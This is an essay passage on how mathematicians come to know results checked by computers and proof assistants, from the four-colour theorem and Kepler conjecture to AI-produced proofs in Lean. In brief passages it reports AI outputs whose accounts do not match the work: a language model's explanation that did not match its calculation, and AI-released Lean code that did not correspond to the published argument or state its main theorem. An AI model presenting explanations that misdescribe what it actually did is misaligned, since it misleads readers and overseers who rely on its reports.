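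But in Melumad and Yun's experiments, people who had used a chatbot felt that they had learned less than people who had searched the web, and the quality of their advice suggests they were right. So using a machine does not always make people overrate themselves. One possible reason is that the Turkish pupils had just solved many problems with help and mistook that success for their own. The people who read a summary had no such success to misjudge, and they may have noticed how little work they had done. Sloman and Rabb found a somewhat different mistake, which people made without reading an explanation or solving anything.

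An older experiment suggests how people can check their own understanding. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out, step by step, how the devices work. Afterwards most people lowered their ratings. The transplant patient could test herself in a similar way on what the clinic's program tells her about grapefruit. Before she asks it whether the juice matters when the drug comes through a drip, she could try to answer the question without looking at the program.

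## Proofs that no one has followed, from 1976 to AI-written mathematics

A pupil who copies a correct answer from a chatbot can still ask her teacher why it is correct. Mathematicians could usually ask a theorem's author the same question, because the author had normally followed the whole proof. Since 1976 they have also accepted theorems whose full proofs nobody has followed.

### Four colours

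According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Countries that meet only at a point don't count as neighbours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the theorem in 1976, using a computer.

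They developed an idea of Kempe's that is easy to follow in its simplest case. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. If it contained a country with only three neighbours, we could shrink that country to a point. The new map would have one country fewer, so four colours would be enough. When we put the country back, its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves a fourth for it. The original map therefore needs only four colours, which contradicts our assumption.

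Every map has a country with five neighbours or fewer, and Kempe's mistake concerned countries with exactly five. Appel and Haken replaced his argument with a list of more than 1,800 larger clusters of countries, which they later cut to 1,482. They showed, largely by hand, that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of these clusters, then used a computer to show that it could not contain any. For each cluster, the program checked whether colourings of the surrounding ring of countries could be extended to the cluster, sometimes after swapping colours in the rest of the map.

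The largest rings had fourteen countries. Such a ring has 199,291 colourings, counting two as the same if swapping colours turns one into the other. Someone who checked one a minute for eight hours a day would need more than a year for a single cluster of this size. The computer took over a thousand hours for the whole list. Other people could rerun the calculation on another machine, but nobody could repeat it by hand.

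### Tymoczko and Burge

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem made mathematics partly empirical. Mathematicians expect to be able to survey a proof, meaning to go through all of it themselves. They could not survey this one, but accepted it because they believed that a certain machine, running a certain program, had given a certain result. Tymoczko called this the report of an experiment, and it depends on physics and engineering as well as logic.

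Tymoczko compared the computer to an imaginary Martian genius called Simon. Simon publishes many ordinary proofs, then begins to write only that he has checked a result himself and that the proof is too long to print. His colleagues come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form, and that we need evidence that the computer is reliable before we accept it.

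Tyler Burge answered in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), extending his earlier defence of default trust. He argued that a mathematician may rely on a computer's result much as she relies on another person's. She needs her eyes to read the printout and may need experience to answer doubts about the machine, but her justification need not rest on either. On his view, someone could know the four-colour theorem a priori without having seen the calculation.

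Burge has a point about ordinary proofs, because a mathematician who works by hand for months also trusts her notes, her memory and her colleagues. But a faulty program could have printed the same list of successes as a sound one. Once somebody raises that doubt, Burge also needs evidence about the program. In practice, he and Tymoczko would recommend much the same checks, though they disagree about what kind of knowledge we have after them.

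Neither view helps anyone see why four colours are enough. The argument about three neighbours gives a reason that a reader can understand and reuse, but a list of 1,482 successes gives no single reason for them all.

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, a leading geometer, said that the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof arose because mathematicians wanted to understand the theorem as well as know it was true. He thought it had little to do with doubts about the result. He compared these mathematicians to a beginner who has a computer print the first 10,000 primes and then finds that he did not really want the list.

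Thurston had also seen human proofs fail in this way. Early in his career he proved many theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. His papers were hard to learn from, and other mathematicians soon began to leave the field. They wanted to understand it for themselves, but he had thought they wanted answers. Later, when he worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining his ideas.

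### The referees who gave up

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof he had completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of twelve referees. After four years they said they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal published the proof anyway, in 2005. By then Hales had started a project to rewrite the whole argument so that software could check every step, and he and his collaborators finished it in 2014. Georges Gonthier had already done the same for the four-colour theorem in 2005.

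### What a proof assistant checks

The programs Hales and Gonthier used are called proof assistants. They depend on a precise idea of proof, which Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, credits to David Hilbert. A formal proof is a list of statements ending with the theorem. Each statement *B* is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, *A* and "if *A*, then *B*". Anyone can check such a list without understanding the subject, by looking for the earlier statements that each new one needs.

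Lean, now the most popular proof assistant, has a richer set of rules but works on the same principle:

1. Someone writes the statement of the theorem in Lean's language, normally with definitions from Mathlib, a library that human experts have checked.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof, which can leave routine steps to the software.
3. Lean fills in those steps and translates the proof into a complete argument from the axioms.
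4. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails.

Neither a language model's fluent wording nor the number of earlier failed attempts affects whether the kernel accepts a proof. The kernel's check is a great advantage over the clinic's program, whose answers about untested fruit nobody could check this way.

The kernel could itself be faulty, and Lean's has had at least one fault that might have let a false proof through. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people have written kernels in several programming languages, since two are unlikely to share a fault. Locke wanted witnesses who had not copied one another for much the same reason.

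People also have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3 and *a*, *b* and *c* are natural numbers. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

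Someone would soon notice that mistake, because no proof of the statement could pass. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone means to state a hard conjecture about odd primes greater than 2 but writes "even" instead of "odd". No even prime is greater than 2, so the statement has no exceptions, and Lean would accept a short, worthless proof of it.

Such mistakes can be hard to find in a long statement. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of journal pages. The definitions needed to state the theorem take about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence for the statement being right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

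Checking a proof in Lean also does not explain why the theorem is true, though working with Lean can help people understand why. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, still had doubts about a difficult proof of his own, and a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze called the program "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is." In this case people wrote the formal proof themselves and had to decide how each part would depend on the others.

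### Hundreds of papers at once

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that solutions to the equations can "blow up". OpenAI published a proof in Lean along with its paper.

A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then compared the two and found that the Lean code did not correspond to the argument in the paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes. Hansen still thinks the code contains a genuine solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, someone who studies the paper to learn why the result is true is reading an argument that Lean has not checked. The language model that added 36 and 59 similarly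 gave an explanation that did not match its calculation, though a reader could easily check that explanation.

On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced the release of 722 manuscripts from the same model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the company posed roughly 4,000 problems. On average, each result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

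Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. The true error rate may be higher than three in 722, because that figure includes only the papers OpenAI had withdrawn by then, and mathematicians had hardly begun to read the rest.

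Less than half of the release came with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and says that in about 38 of these cases the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think it did.

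In late October OpenAI also claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of modern physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee says it wants to be convinced before releasing anything. Outsiders are therefore in a worse position than the man in Locke's example, who took the word of a geometer who had followed the proof.

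Mathematicians reacted to these releases very differently. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said that one of the October results, on the zeta function, would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal. But Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* also reports that more than two dozen Fields medalists had signed an open letter against the AI companies, warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics.

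### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the spread of the prime numbers with the points where the zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all these points lie on a single line. If they do, the number of primes below any limit stays as close as possible to the usual estimate. Hardly any mathematician doubted the conjecture, and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that computers had already confirmed it for trillions of points.

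On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. He chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, and he admitted that he did not yet fully understand the parts Claude had worked out. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* quotes his warning that his own summary of those parts "might make zero sense".

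The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several kernels accepted the result, including two that have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

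Hindustan Times later wrote that no outsider had reported checking that the code states the real problem. The certificate of 21 November contradicts this for the Riemann hypothesis, but the remark does fit a second result from the same day, a stronger claim about the Navier–Stokes equations by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

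James Maynard of Oxford said he was 98 or 99% certain that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis (RH) was correct, about as certain as Hales's referees had been of his. But since mathematicians had expected the hypothesis to be true, he said, "We really wanted to know why it was true." Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin," and defended Alpöge, who in his view had found the proof without claiming to have written it in the usual sense.

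That work may take a long time. Alpöge himself says the code is full of garbage and expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Terence Tao's proposal that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for what he calls "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding the right proof of it. An explanation may also come from Alessandro Maria Masullo's draft proof of more than 900 pages, which he wrote without AI but says is far from ready.

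### Would Locke say that anyone knows it?

Locke said the man who took the geometer's word had only probability, because he relied on the geometer instead of following the proof. Some mathematicians now say the same about relying on Lean. Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He says he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, say mathematicians value proofs because a proof gives a reader a reason to believe the result without relying on testimony, since the reader can in principle check it alone.

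A defender of Lean can reply that its kernel is a better authority than a geometer, because an expert can inspect the kernel in a way that nobody can inspect a geometer's mind. The kernel is short enough for her to read. She might also follow a proof that it accepts only valid arguments, and then she would see for herself why it deserves trust.

But she would also have to believe that a computer ran the kernel properly on these 17 million lines, and she cannot see that by comparing ideas. Tymoczko called this premise an experiment. By Locke's standard she still has only probability, though an extremely high one. His verdict on the trusting man therefore applies to her, and for now it seems to apply to Alpöge too.

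High probability is enough for many purposes. Mathematicians have proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and they can now drop the assumption, just as the trusting man could work out the angles of a four-sided figure. But he could also ask the geometer why a triangle on a globe has different angles. Nobody can yet use Alpöge's proof to answer such questions about the Riemann hypothesis.

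Suppose a clerk checked the code herself to meet Locke's standard for knowledge. At ten seconds a line and 2,000 hours a year, she would need about 24 years, and longer if she filled in the routine steps that the code leaves out. Locke counted a remembered proof as knowledge, so he would have to say at the end that she knew the hypothesis was true. But she might still be unable to tell Maynard why it was true.
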